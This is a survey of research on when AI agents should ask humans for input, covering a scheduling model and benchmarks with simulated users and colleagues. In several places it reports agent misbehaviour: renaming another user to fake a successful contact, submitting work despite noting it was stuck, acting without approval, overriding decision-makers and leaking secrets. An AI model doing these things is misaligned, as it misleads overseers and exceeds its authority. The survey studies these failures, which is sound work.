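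For example, suppose two agents have finished their work, only the manager can answer their questions, and the manager is free half the time. If the tasks have urgencies of 4 and 1, the manager should answer the more urgent question first. The other task then waits two extra periods on average, which gives a delay of 2 when weighted by its urgency of 1. By including these weighted delays, the policy can account for the benefit of a search to the other agents, because the search may spare the manager a question.

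Comparing questions in pairs can miss a shortage of the manager's time that arises only in larger groups. Suppose twelve agents each have nine units of work left and the manager can answer one question per period. Any two questions can wait until near the end without conflict, so every pairwise price is zero, but all twelve cannot wait that long. When options seemed equal, a version of the policy that postponed questions had a cost 43% above that of the best plan, while a version that preferred to have a question answered matched the best plan. When searching can no longer help, the policy's cost is provably at most twice the minimum.

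### How well the pairwise policy performs

Wang and colleagues tested the policy on 864 synthetic sets of three or four tasks, small enough for them to calculate the minimum cost exactly. They compared it with three standard rules. Always Ask never searches, and sends the most urgent question whenever none is pending. Random-order Ask does the same, but sends questions in random order instead of by urgency. Search Once Then Ask finishes the independent work, searches once, and asks if the search fails. They also tested a policy that plans each task as if no other task needed the manager.

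| Policy | Mean cost above the minimum | Largest cost above the minimum | Average saving from using the pairwise policy instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.87% | – |
| Each task planned alone | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always Ask | 30.9% | 236.2% | 18.2% |
| Random-order Ask | 58.8% | 330.9% | 30.6% |
| Search Once Then Ask | 43.1% | 138.3% | 28.7% |

Most of the saving over the standard rules comes from planning each task well. Coordination between tasks adds only 1.1% on average in these small sets, but 12.1% in simulations with 48 tasks. Always Ask does fairly well when the manager is always free (6.3% above the minimum) and badly when the manager is free a quarter of the time (60.1% above). Search Once Then Ask was not optimal in any of the 864 sets, partly because it leaves every question until the independent work is finished.

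In an accompanying case study, a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, carried out sets of four supplier-selection tasks. It extracted quotes, calculated costs, searched packets of documents for a delivery limit, and chose suppliers. A script played the manager. The model made no errors in 640 supplier choices, and it correctly recognised whether each of its 367 searches had found the limit. The pairwise policy had the lowest mean cost in all four settings, though it tied with two other policies in one.

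The pairwise policy's clearest gain over planning each task alone came when the manager was rarely free and searching was expensive. It saved 11.2% on average, but with only ten sets of tasks, the standard error is about nine percentage points. A larger simulation of the same setting gives a better estimate, 9.4%. The case study shows that the policy can direct real language-model agents. The policy decided when each agent searched, worked or asked, so the study didn't test whether such agents would make good choices themselves.

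### Real schedules and real tasks

The model assumes that the manager's availability is independent from one period to the next, and its results depend heavily on this assumption. For example, an agent might ask at the start of four units of work, with a manager who is free a quarter of the time. If availability is random in each period, the purchase takes 5.3 periods on average. If the manager checks messages exactly once every four periods, the answer always arrives before the work is done and the purchase takes 4 periods. If the manager is free for ten periods and then away for thirty, a purchase that starts at a random moment takes about 13.5 periods on average.

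A test that specifies only average availability could therefore be easy or very hard. The third manager is closer to real life, because people work in sessions and often answer several questions together. With such a manager, an agent should have its questions ready when a session starts. It can also treat a reply as evidence that the manager is still there, and send any remaining questions immediately.

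Reply times also depend on the question and how the agent asks it. In Scerri and colleagues' office, people took about five minutes to answer a prompt on their workstation and an hour on a handheld device. They took about two days to decide whether to give a research presentation. A single availability figure for each person would miss these differences.

The model also assumes that the controller knows all the relevant probabilities, though the pairwise policy still works well when the estimates are moderately wrong. Across 144 sets of four tasks, its mean cost was 0.10% above the minimum with correct estimates, and at most 0.74% above when the controller misjudged the manager's availability or the chance of a successful search. In the worst single case, the cost was 10.3% above the minimum. When the controller underestimated the manager's availability by 0.2, planning each task alone worked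 better than the pairwise policy. An agent new to an office could easily make larger errors than those tested.

An agent could learn these probabilities on the job. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) describes a way for a robot to learn them while asking office workers where it is. After 5,000 simulated runs, the robot estimated the availability of two people at 67% and 41%, when the true values were 70% and 40%. But few finance officers will receive thousands of requests from one agent, so an agent in an office would need to start with better information, such as calendars or colleagues' experience.

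Finally, each task in the model has one missing requirement, and the independent work never needs redoing. In practice, the missing information may affect most of the job. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a clarification helped at different stages of a long task. Clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work, whereas clarifying an input remained useful until about halfway. Agents that received either kind of clarification after the midpoint did worse than agents that never asked.

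This strengthens the case for asking early, especially about the goal. If the agent spends two periods comparing packing machines and then learns that the manager wanted to lease one, much of that work is wasted. The calculation of avoidable waiting would have to include the wasted work. Some questions arise only from an earlier answer, so even an agent that asks as early as possible may have to wait twice.

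### When the answer may be wrong

In Wang, Liu and Wang's model, an answer settles the requirement. If answers can be wrong, the agent must decide how much to trust each one and whether to check it. Rosenthal and colleagues give each person an availability and an accuracy. Someone who replies 70% of the time and is right in half of their replies gives a correct answer to 35% of requests.

An unreliable answer is worth less, and sometimes nothing. Suppose the machine must arrive in either March or April, and past orders make the agent 70% confident that it is March. If the manager is right 90% of the time, following the manager's answer raises the agent's chance of being right from 70% to 90%. If the manager is right only 60% of the time, the agent should stay with March whatever the manager replies, so asking doesn't help.

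*HARPS* (2021) found the same pattern in simulations of a robot that asked a human helper questions. A helper who was right half the time did not significantly improve the robot's performance, but one who was right only 30% of the time was useful, because the robot could assume the opposite of each answer. The robot did slightly better when it assumed that the helper was less accurate than they really were.

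Checking an answer also changes the best time to ask. In the purchase example, the agent has four units of work and the manager is free with probability 0.25 in each period. Asking only the manager, at the start, makes the purchase take 5.3 periods on average. If a warehouse lead is free equally often and independently of the manager, asking the manager at the start and then confirming the answer with the lead raises the average to 8.2 periods. Asking both at the start raises it to only 6.3.

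Suppose the manager is wrong 10% of the time, a wrong date is as bad as 20 periods of delay, and comparing the manager's answer with the lead's reveals the correct date. Checking then saves the equivalent of 2 periods on average. Asking the lead after the manager adds 2.9 periods, so it isn't worthwhile. Asking both at the start adds only 1, so it is worthwhile as long as the extra interruption does less harm than one more period of delay.

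## Tests in which a language model plays the user

Human collaborators cost too much for most evaluations, so testers often replace them with user simulators, which are language models instructed to play the user or another person. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to play both the agent and a customer. Simulating the customer cost about six cents per task, and one run of all 279 tasks cost about $40.

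### How a simulated customer works

τ²-bench extends a test from the year before. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, put the agent on the customer-service desk of an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). Each task runs as follows:

1. The agent receives the company's policy and a set of tools for reading and changing its database.
2. The simulator receives a hidden instruction describing who the customer is, what they want and how they behave.
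3. The simulator opens the conversation, and the two sides take turns. The agent can use its tools between messages, but the simulator sees only what the agent writes to the customer.
4. The simulator ends the conversation when it judges that the customer has finished.
5. A program compares the final database with the correct one, and checks that the agent told the customer any facts the task required.

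In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. Under the hidden instruction, the customer then chooses whichever option saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else in the database, and mentions both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. Any conversation that leads to this result passes.

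Checking the database works only if each task has a single correct outcome. If the instruction didn't specify a payment method, for example, the simulator might choose a different one each time. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each shop task more than 40 times and rewrote unclear instructions. As a result, the simulated customer has a settled answer to every question that matters, while a manager choosing a packing machine may still be undecided. The database check also has the weakness described earlier for payments. An agent that returns the bottle without asking the customer to confirm breaks the shop's policy but still passes.

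### Measuring repeated success

Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If the agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over all tasks. The denominator counts the ways to choose *k* of the *n* attempts, and the numerator counts the choices that contain only successes.

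Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts. Its pass^1 is 6/8, or 75%. Of the 28 ways to choose two attempts, 15 contain only successes, so its pass^2 is 54%. Its pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%, and its pass^8 is zero. The more common measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For the same agent, pass@2 is 96%.

GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded in about 61% of attempts at the shop tasks (pass^1) and in all eight attempts at about 25% of the tasks (pass^8). If every task had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been only 2%. The model must therefore have handled some tasks reliably and others hardly ever. This is easier to manage than random failure because a company can keep the hard tasks away from the agent.

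The simulator can also cause failures. Barres and colleagues had annotators read 50 shop conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the customer. In 12% of them, the simulator made an error that prevented the agent from completing the task, such as contradicting the customer's own goal. If such errors occurred at random, even a perfect agent would have a pass^8 of only 0.88⁸, or 36%. Errors probably cluster in certain tasks, which would raise that figure, but testers should still read some failed conversations before blaming the agent.

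### When the user has to act

The customer in τ-bench only supplies information and consent. τ²-bench adds a telephone company whose customers can operate a simulated phone through 30 tools of their own. If airplane mode has cut off a customer's mobile data, the agent can look up the account but cannot operate the phone. It has to ask what the status bar shows, work out the problem from the reply, and explain what to switch off.

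A program builds the tasks by combining up to nine small faults, each with a known fix and a test that shows whether the fix worked. The phone's state also limits what the simulator can plausibly report, so it makes fewer mistakes. Annotators found errors that blocked the task in 6% of these conversations.

An agent may fail such a task because it misdiagnosed the fault or because it couldn't guide the customer through the repair. To tell these apart, Barres and colleagues ran the telephone tasks in three ways:

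- Normal: the agent diagnoses the fault and guides the customer.
- No user: the agent gets a written summary of the problem and controls the phone itself, so it needs only to reason.
- Known plan: the agent gets the correct sequence of steps for both sides, so it needs mainly to guide the customer.

GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks in the normal condition. Its success rate was 18 percentage points higher with no user, and that of o4-mini, another 2025 model, was 25 points higher. Both models also did better when given the plan than in the normal condition, so reasoning was a second source of failure. The no-user condition slightly exaggerates how hard it is to guide someone, because the written summary also includes the criteria for success, which the agent otherwise has to work out from the conversation.

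The gap narrowed from 30–40 points to less than 20 on tasks that needed more steps. In the normal condition, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini solved almost none of the tasks with more than seven steps. Direct control of the phone helped them less when the reasoning was also too hard for them. Agents also tended to do better when the customer was a patient office administrator than when the customer was a retired librarian who was easily flustered and volunteered nothing.

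Later models have long overtaken GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so these scores provide little evidence about current agents. Evaluators can still use the three-way comparison to find out whether a newer agent needs to improve its reasoning or its explanations.

### Noticing that something is missing

A customer-service agent expects to question the customer. An agent with a written assignment may not realise that it needs to ask anything. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this with 300 software and database tasks that leading models could usually solve. For each task, annotators created three to five gaps:

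- Missing information (42% of gaps). A question about "quick pit stops" in motor racing doesn't define quick.
- Ambiguous requests (36%). A query asks for countries in the Middle East, and people disagree about which ones count.
- Contradictions (22%). A request for statistics on northern California schools names schools in the south.

The annotators stored the correct answers where the agent could not find them. They kept a task only if models solved it at most 5% of the time without help and at least one model usually solved it when given all the answers. An agent can therefore rarely pass by guessing, as it might if the missing detail were a delivery date.

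Most of the gaps become visible only after the work has begun. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the gaps in the database tasks when it had only the written request, and 61% when it could also access the database.

The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions at any time. This simulator is much simpler than the one in τ-bench. A language model compares the question with the stored gaps and returns either the matching answer or the words "irrelevant question".

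Trinh and colleagues score the questions in two ways. Precision is the share of questions that address a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking. Ask-F1 combines them:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a task has four gaps, and an agent must resolve all of them to complete it. An agent that asks five questions and resolves three gaps has a precision of 60%, a recall of 75% and an Ask-F1 of 67%. An agent that asks 40 questions and resolves all four has an Ask-F1 of only 18%, even though only this agent can complete the task. The measure discourages pestering, but it doesn't account for how busy the person is, which affects how many wasted questions a correct result is worth. It also counts a sensible question as irrelevant if the annotators didn't foresee it.

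In April 2026, all four models tested did far worse when they had to ask the simulated user questions. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model and type of task | All details given | Had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
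| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |

*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a short summary of the study, describes this as a fall from up to 89% to as low as 4%. Those figures are the top of one range and the bottom of another, and no single model fell that far. Across both types of task, GPT-5.3 Codex fell from about 77% to 4%, and Claude Opus 4.6 from about 80% to 24%.

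The models failed in different ways, which suggests that noticing a gap and acting on it are separate skills. The GPT models rarely noticed the gaps and built on wrong assumptions. Gemini found more gaps in the database tasks, but its questions were often too broad to get an answer. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway, which happened in 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment problems.

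### What has changed since April

Scores have risen quickly. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3 and Grok 4.7 with 76.0. The margins of error are more than four points, so the order of these three is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.0.

Part of the rise since April may come from a change in testing. The leaderboard scores for GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 match their April results, but Claude Opus 4.6's score has gone from 24 to 38.3. Even measured from 38.3, the best score has doubled in under eight months. The claim that leading agents seldom ask for what they need no longer holds, at least when their instructions mention a knowledgeable colleague, as they do in this test.

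Training could explain some of the improvement. Trinh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3 32B, on 120 tasks with a reward for each useful question and a smaller penalty for each useless one. Its Ask-F1 rose by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks, and training on one type of task also helped on the other. This suggests the model learned something more general than where these annotators put the gaps. However, 200 of the benchmark's 300 tasks are public, so developers can train on most of them.

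Good judgement in one test doesn't guarantee it in another. GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly perfect decisions about when to check an unreliable partner in Chu and Huang's scenarios, which stated the odds and costs. On HiL-Bench, where the model has to discover that there is a decision to make, it scored 32.3.

### Decisions that appear midway

An agent can need its user even when no one has deliberately removed a detail from the task. For example, a manager may have no opinion about refurbished machines until the agent finds that the only one available in time is refurbished. *JarvisBench* (Chen and Chen, 2026) contains tasks in which such decisions arise from the work itself. It has 20 tasks for single agents and 10 projects in which two or three agents work on connected parts.

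A language model plays the user, following a fixed profile of preferences, private information and authority. A separate model, Jarvis, watches the agent as it works. When Jarvis judges that the user should make a decision, it pauses the agent before its next action, asks the user one question, and passes the answer to the agent as guidance. A grader then scores the result from 0 to 100 against a weighted list of criteria that covers the quality of the work and whether it fits the user's decision.

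With GPT-5.6 Sol as Jarvis, scores improved for every working agent that completed the comparison:

| Working agent, single-agent tasks | Alone | With Jarvis | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 83.1 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 58.1 | 77.7 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 51.6 | 76.3 | 0.85 |
| GLM 5.2 | 51.0 | 75.6 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 | 67.1 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.2 | 62.1 | 0.55 |

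On the multi-agent projects, the gains ranged from 12.5 to 28.2 points. Most of these gains took fewer than one question per task on average, so a well-chosen question can help a lot. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 34 points per question when GPT-5.6 Sol acted as Jarvis, the model that questions the user. It gained 14 points per question when Jarvis was GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker model that asked more questions.

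An agent working alone couldn't contact the user after the initial request, so the gain combines the benefit of reaching the user with that of Jarvis's judgement about when to ask. The comparison therefore doesn't show that agents need a separate model to ask on their behalf. A fairer comparison would let the working agent ask its own questions. Twenty tasks are also too few to rank the agents with much confidence.

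### How much involvement helps

HAS-Bench varies how much the simulated person takes part. Wu and colleagues define five levels of involvement but tested only three:

| Level | What the person does | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Nothing | Yes |
| Minimal input | Answers or approves at a few key points | No |
| Equal partnership | Clarifies, gives feedback and approves, mostly when the agent asks | Yes |
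| Agent-assisted | Also volunteers guidance | Yes |
| Human-driven | Directs the work throughout | No |

The benchmark has 397 tasks in six domains: retail, telecoms, airlines, coding, research and bargaining. Five models from 2024 and 2025 played the agent. On average, moving from full automation to equal partnership raised the success rate by 8.4 percentage points and the score for partly completed work by 11.5 points.

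GPT-4.1 made the most striking gains, on the research tasks. It failed 26 of the 30 tasks alone and completed 17 of those 26 with a partner, a recovery rate of 65.4%. Its average score rose by 36.7 points. Across all six domains, it recovered 28.1% of its failures on average.

Some agents did no better with a partner. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, couldn't use the partner's answers. Claude Sonnet 4 completed none of the research tasks at either level. It delivered a finished proposal for 87% of them but consulted its partner less than any other model in any domain. GPT-4.1 completed two fewer of the 31 airline tasks with a partner than without one.

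Wu and colleagues then had the simulated person volunteer information at a fixed point in the coding and research tasks. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 52.2% to 63.5% in coding but only from 66.7% to 70.0% in research. With the extra input, the agent completed 27 tasks it had previously failed, but failed 13 it had previously completed. A language model classified the input as too early in seven of those 13 tasks and as redundant or distracting in the other six. A human colleague might choose a better moment, so these failures are stronger evidence against badly timed help than against volunteering help in general.

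Another experiment allowed only one kind of human input at a time. In tasks with actions that required permission, GPT-4.1 never acted without approval when it could ask for control. When it could ask only for clarification or only for feedback, it had no way to get approval, so the safe choice was not to act. It avoided unauthorised actions in just 51% and 54% of those tasks, respectively.

The simulated person's character affected success rates much more in some domains than in others. Wu and colleagues gave each domain three personas, such as a collaborator, a hard bargainer and a compromiser for the bargaining tasks. The gap in success rate between the easiest and hardest persona was 63 percentage points in bargaining, 33 in research and 22 in coding, but less than seven in the three customer-service domains. Success also varied with the model that played the person. On a sample of 60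 tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 27% to 40% with different simulated partners, compared with 15% when it worked alone.

### Users who are rude, vague or distracted

Most simulated users are polite and stay on topic. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* tests agents with simulated customers who ask for services the company doesn't offer, wander off topic, lose their temper, or send fragments of messages. A program tracks what each customer has said and makes sure the agent eventually receives all the information it needs. Any drop in success therefore comes from the customer's behavior rather than from missing information.

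Five models from 2024 and 2025 took part in the experiment, on τ-bench and on a set of booking tasks. Averaged over the models and both sets of tasks, success fell by the following proportions:

| Customer's behaviour | Average relative fall in success |
|---|---|
| Wandering off the subject | 29% |
| Incomplete messages | 18% |
| Requests for unavailable services | 12% |
| Impatience | 11% |

Small talk hurt agents' performance the most, partly because customers complained when the agent ignored their remarks, and these complaints used up more of the 30 steps allowed per task. Impatience also used up steps, because agents apologized.

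On τ-bench, the strongest model, GPT-4.1-mini, succeeded in 45.5% of tasks with cooperative customers, 45.1% with impatient ones and 45.4% with those who sent incomplete messages. Its success rate fell to 38.1% when customers were impatient and also sent incomplete messages. Testing each behaviour separately could therefore miss most of this drop.

*ECom-Bench* (2025) shows a larger effect in online shopping. GPT-4o had a pass^1 of 58.3% with calm, patient and clear customers and 40.0% with angry, impatient and vague ones. Its pass^3 fell from 30% to 10%. Vagueness alone lowered pass^1 to 45.0%, while anger alone lowered it only to 55.0%. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary tasks, because the researchers chose 20 tasks in which the customer's character made a big difference.

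Training on cooperative users may leave agents unprepared for difficult ones. In the study of uncooperative customers, a small model trained only on pleasant conversations succeeded in 92% of booking tasks with cooperative customers but 61% when customers asked for unavailable services. Adding difficult customers to the training data raised the 61% to 86% without reducing success with cooperative customers. Testers can generate difficult users in bulk with the software described in *AgentWorld* (2026), which creates hundreds of simulated users with randomly drawn personality scores and lets a tester make most of them impatient.

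### What instant replies hide

Simulated users let a tester change one condition and keep everything else the same. For example, a simulated customer can report the same phone fault to two agents, or to one agent tested with and without control of the phone. Simulation is therefore well suited to finding out whether an agent failed to notice missing information, asked a poor question, or couldn't use the answer.

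The simulated user nearly always answers at once. In τ-bench, nothing happens between the agent's message and the customer's reply. HiL-Bench returns an answer as soon as the agent asks, and HAS-Bench and JarvisBench pause the agent until the reply arrives. Even the impatient simulated customers keep replying, though they get angrier.

When the simulated user answers instantly, an agent has no waiting time to fill with other work, and asking late matters only if earlier work has to be redone. If the manager in the earlier purchase example always answered immediately, asking at the end would take no longer than asking at the start. An agent could therefore get a perfect score on any of these tests without having to send a reminder, find someone else to ask, or decide how long to wait.

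## Tests with simulated colleagues and a simulated clock

The simulated users in the tests above already know the answer and give it at once. An agent buying the packing machine may first have to find out who knows the delivery date, then keep working until that person replies. Researchers added these difficulties one at a time, first by spreading the information over several simulated colleagues and later by giving the simulated office a clock.

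### Finding out who knows

Jhamtani and colleagues released PeopleJoin in February 2025. Its 500 question-answering tasks take place in made-up organisations of 2 to 20 people. Each person holds one document, usually a database table, and one person asks the agent a question. The agent can read that person's document, look up colleagues in a directory and message them. It needs information from 1.5 other people on average. In a quarter of the tasks, two people each hold half of a table that the agent needs.

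A language model scores each answer 0, 50 or 100. The researchers also measure the burden on people by counting the messages, the words in them and the people involved. The researchers know who holds which table, so they can calculate how many of the agent's contacts were necessary.

| Strategy | Answer score | Messages per task, including the user's | Share of contacts that were necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
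| Choose whom to ask, and follow up | 54.8 | 9.0 | 61% |
| Send everyone the user's question once | 34.6 | 11.4 | 37% |
| Ask no colleagues | 19.2 | 4.1 | – |
| Ideal agent | 100 | 7.0 | 100% |

GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, produced the first three rows, so the scores are out of date. The comparison between strategies is less dated. Asking everyone took more messages than choosing whom to ask and led to worse answers, probably because a colleague with half of the information can't answer the user's whole question. The agent has to break the question into parts that each person can answer.

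GPT-4 Turbo did best, scoring 87.5, when nobody in the organisation had the information and it only had to report this. It scored 38.0 when it had to follow a referral from one colleague to another. The researchers read 40 of its imperfect answers. In 30%, the agent had answered wrongly without contacting everyone it needed. In another 25%, it had worded a question so badly or so narrowly that colleagues concluded they couldn't help.

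Counting messages is a crude measure of burden, because a question that takes ten seconds to answer counts the same as one that takes an hour. Jhamtani and colleagues also left out how busy people are, how quickly they reply and how reliable their answers are. An agent that contacts three people at once therefore scores no higher than one that waits for each reply before contacting the next person.

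### An office without a clock

PeopleJoin mainly tests information gathering. *The Agent Company* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software company where the agent also has to do the work. The 175 tasks include programming, project management, finance and human resources. The agent uses the company's websites for code, files and project tracking, and can message colleagues on its chat system. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays the colleagues, each with a role and responsibilities.

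The graders award points for milestones, which lets them check whether the agent consulted the right person. In one task, the agent fills in part of a US tax form. It gets five points for answering all 16 questions correctly and three for contacting the finance director about two ambiguous ones. An agent that guesses the ambiguous answers correctly still does not get the three points.

In the later version of the study, the best agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro and completed 30.3% of the tasks. That figure is a weak measure of how well agents work with colleagues, since only 41 tasks in an early version involved colleagues. Agents also failed because they got lost in office software or couldn't close a pop-up window.

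Two of the failures involved dealing with colleagues. In one, the agent asked a colleague, Alex, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi and explained why, but the agent never contacted her and treated the task as finished. In the other, the agent couldn't find the person it needed on the chat system, so it changed another user's name to that person's. A program that checked only whether someone with the right name had received a message would have passed this. In a real company, the next employee to look up that name would have written to the wrong person. Xu and colleagues give these cases as examples, so the cases don't show how common such behaviour was.

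The 30% figure is for models from early 2025 and is a poor guide to current agents, because scores on office tasks have changed quickly since then. On CoworkerBench, a newer and different test, GPT-5.5 from April 2026 passed 20.3% of tasks on a single run, and Astra 6.2, from November, passed more than three times as many.

### A simulated workday

CoworkerBench, from November 2026, combines simulated colleagues with a simulated clock. The agent gets a job rather than a single assignment. It starts with its name, its position, and a folder of material a new employee would get, such as the company handbook. Some work is already in its inbox, and more arrives during the day. The benchmark has 100 workdays covering 60 occupations, with 482 simulated colleagues, or about five per workday.

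One simulated workday tests what an agent does when the person who knows the answer is busy. The agent is a financial analyst who owes the finance chief a slide deck by 16:00. The marketing chief insists that a figure on the company dashboard is wrong and wants the agent to change it before she writes to the chief executive at 10:00. The colleague who knows how the company calculates the figure is in a meeting until 11:00. He then explains that the figure is right but includes more types of cost than she expected. An agent that gives in at 9:45 and tells her the figure is probably wrong fails the task. It would do better to tell her that it can't yet confirm whether the figure is wrong, and work on the slides until 11:00.

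Barres and colleagues wrote 566 checks for the 100 workdays, and the agent passes a workday only if it passes every check. Some checks require an action, such as warning a colleague about a delay, and others forbid one, such as repeating something said in confidence. For each check, they recorded where the agent could have learned what it should do. They also wrote a reference solution that passes every check, and deliberately flawed ones that should fail.

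The colleagues choose most of their own words, so they are less predictable than a script. To keep them in check, the researchers wrote an average of 5.8 rules for each colleague, which the model playing the colleague never sees. For example, the marketing chief must not agree to leave the dashboard alone before 10:30. After each run, a second model checks whether the colleagues followed their rules. Software also discards the run if a scripted event did not happen as written. In a separate study of 798 runs, 2.9% contained a broken rule that could have changed the result of a check. This is lower than the 12% of τ-bench shop conversations in which the simulated customer blocked the task, although the two teams counted errors differently.

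### How the simulated clock works

A simulated clock keeps a test's own time, which moves by the test's rules. In CoworkerBench, only the agent's actions move it:

1. Each turn the agent takes uses 30 simulated seconds, whichever model is playing and however long it thinks.
2. A colleague notices a message after a set delay, typically 12 minutes, and then answers without using any further time.
3. The agent can wait for a length of time it chooses, or until something reaches it.
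4. Scheduled events that fall within a turn or a wait happen at their own times.

The agent can take at most 200 turns, which use up 100 simulated minutes. A typical workday lasts eight hours, so at least 380 minutes of a full day can pass only if the agent chooses to wait. Waiting is therefore one of the agent's actions, and it reduces the time left before the next deadline.

Suppose the agent asks a colleague a question at 9:00, and the colleague notices it at 9:12. The agent can take about 24 turns in the meantime, so it could finish a good deal of independent work. If it waits for the next message instead, it gets the reply at the same time but has done none of that work. If it chooses a two-hour wait, it won't act on the reply until 11:00. If the colleague is away and nobody else writes, waiting for the next message could take the agent past its deadline.

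Each turn takes the same amount of simulated time for every model, so a slow model has as much simulated time as a fast one. When an agent misses a deadline, it has usually done things in the wrong order or waited at the wrong time. The measure is coarse, though, because an agent that asks at 9:00 and one that asks at 14:00 both pass if they meet a 16:00 deadline, even though the first finished hours earlier. CoworkerBench doesn't calculate the avoidable waiting defined in the section on theory.

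The three runs of each workday also use the same schedule, which makes agents easier to compare but doesn't test how an agent would have done if the colleague's meeting had ended at 10:00 or run until 15:00. The delays are mild. A colleague who typically notices a message within 12 minutes is much faster than the typical email user described earlier.

### How current models did

The table shows each model at the highest reasoning effort tested, meaning the setting that allows it to think the most before acting.

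| Model | Workdays passed on one run | Workdays passed on all three runs | Required actions missed | Forbidden actions taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra 6.2 | 68.2% | 50.0% | 5.5% | 14.2% |
| Fable 5.2 | 57.3% | 36.0% | 6.9% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.3% | 40.0% | 6.3% | 23.5% |
| Astra 6 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 6.7% | 23.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 24.0% | 9.4% | 20.0% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 35.0% | 22.0% | 19.6% | 20.0% |
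| Hy4 | 32.3% | 13.0% | 16.9% | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 26.0% | 13.0% | 19.3% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 | 18.2% | 8.1% | 22.2% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 | 17.7% | 5.4% | 16.4% | 40.6% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 13.7% | 3.0% | 21.6% | 42.8% |

These percentages don't estimate how much office work an agent could do. The researchers kept a workday only if at least one of four models had failed it during development, so the set excludes workdays that all four passed. The grading also seems slightly lenient. Human reviewers examined 73 earlier runs that the grading model had passed and rejected eight.

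Every model was worse at holding back than at getting things done, although the difference was tiny for Muse Wonder. The same agent could also behave differently on identical workdays. Astra 6.2 passed one of its three runs as a television programming director, but in the other two it offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had agreed.

The next table groups the failed checks by what the agent did. The counts combine all eleven models, nine of which ran at two levels of reasoning effort.

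| What the agent did | Failed checks | Most common form |
|---|---|---|
| Left part of the job undone | 1,529 | Overlooked a better option that was available (594) |
| Wasn't there when it mattered | 1,131 | Waited past a known deadline (573) |
| Revealed something private | 1,117 | Hinted at a secret while refusing to share it (333) |
| Said something before it was true | 989 | Stated a guess as fact (368) |
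| Went around the person in charge | 918 | Put its own judgement above the decision-maker's (309) |
| Acted without checking or permission | 544 | Didn't ask the person who knew (274) |

The second row comes closest to measuring how well agents deal with slow colleagues. Agents waited too long, left for the day while messages were still coming in (450 failed checks), or worked out a reply but never sent it (108). Failures in this row fell the most with extra reasoning, from an average of 4.5 to 2.2 per 100 checks. Failures in which the agent revealed a secret or overstepped its role showed no clear change.

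Timing was also a small problem for the best model. Astra 6.2 left work undone in 1.8% of checks, a figure that includes every case in which it was absent when needed. A strong agent can therefore manage its waiting well when colleagues answer within minutes and a tool wakes it for each message. This is encouraging, but it is easier than working with a finance officer who takes a week to reply.

The scores don't seem to depend much on which model plays the simulated colleagues. Barres et al. repeated 30 workdays with two other models in those roles and found no significant change for any of the three agents tested. But with so few workdays, they could have missed a difference of several percentage points. The largest change, a fall of 14.4 points for Kimi K3.1, was about as large as the difference between two sets of runs with the same simulated colleagues.

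### What the workday leaves out

The clock's design causes some of the gaps. Colleagues act instantly at fixed moments, so the agent can't take part in a live meeting, where people interrupt each other and a decision can pass before anyone objects. Meetings in CoworkerBench take place over chat.

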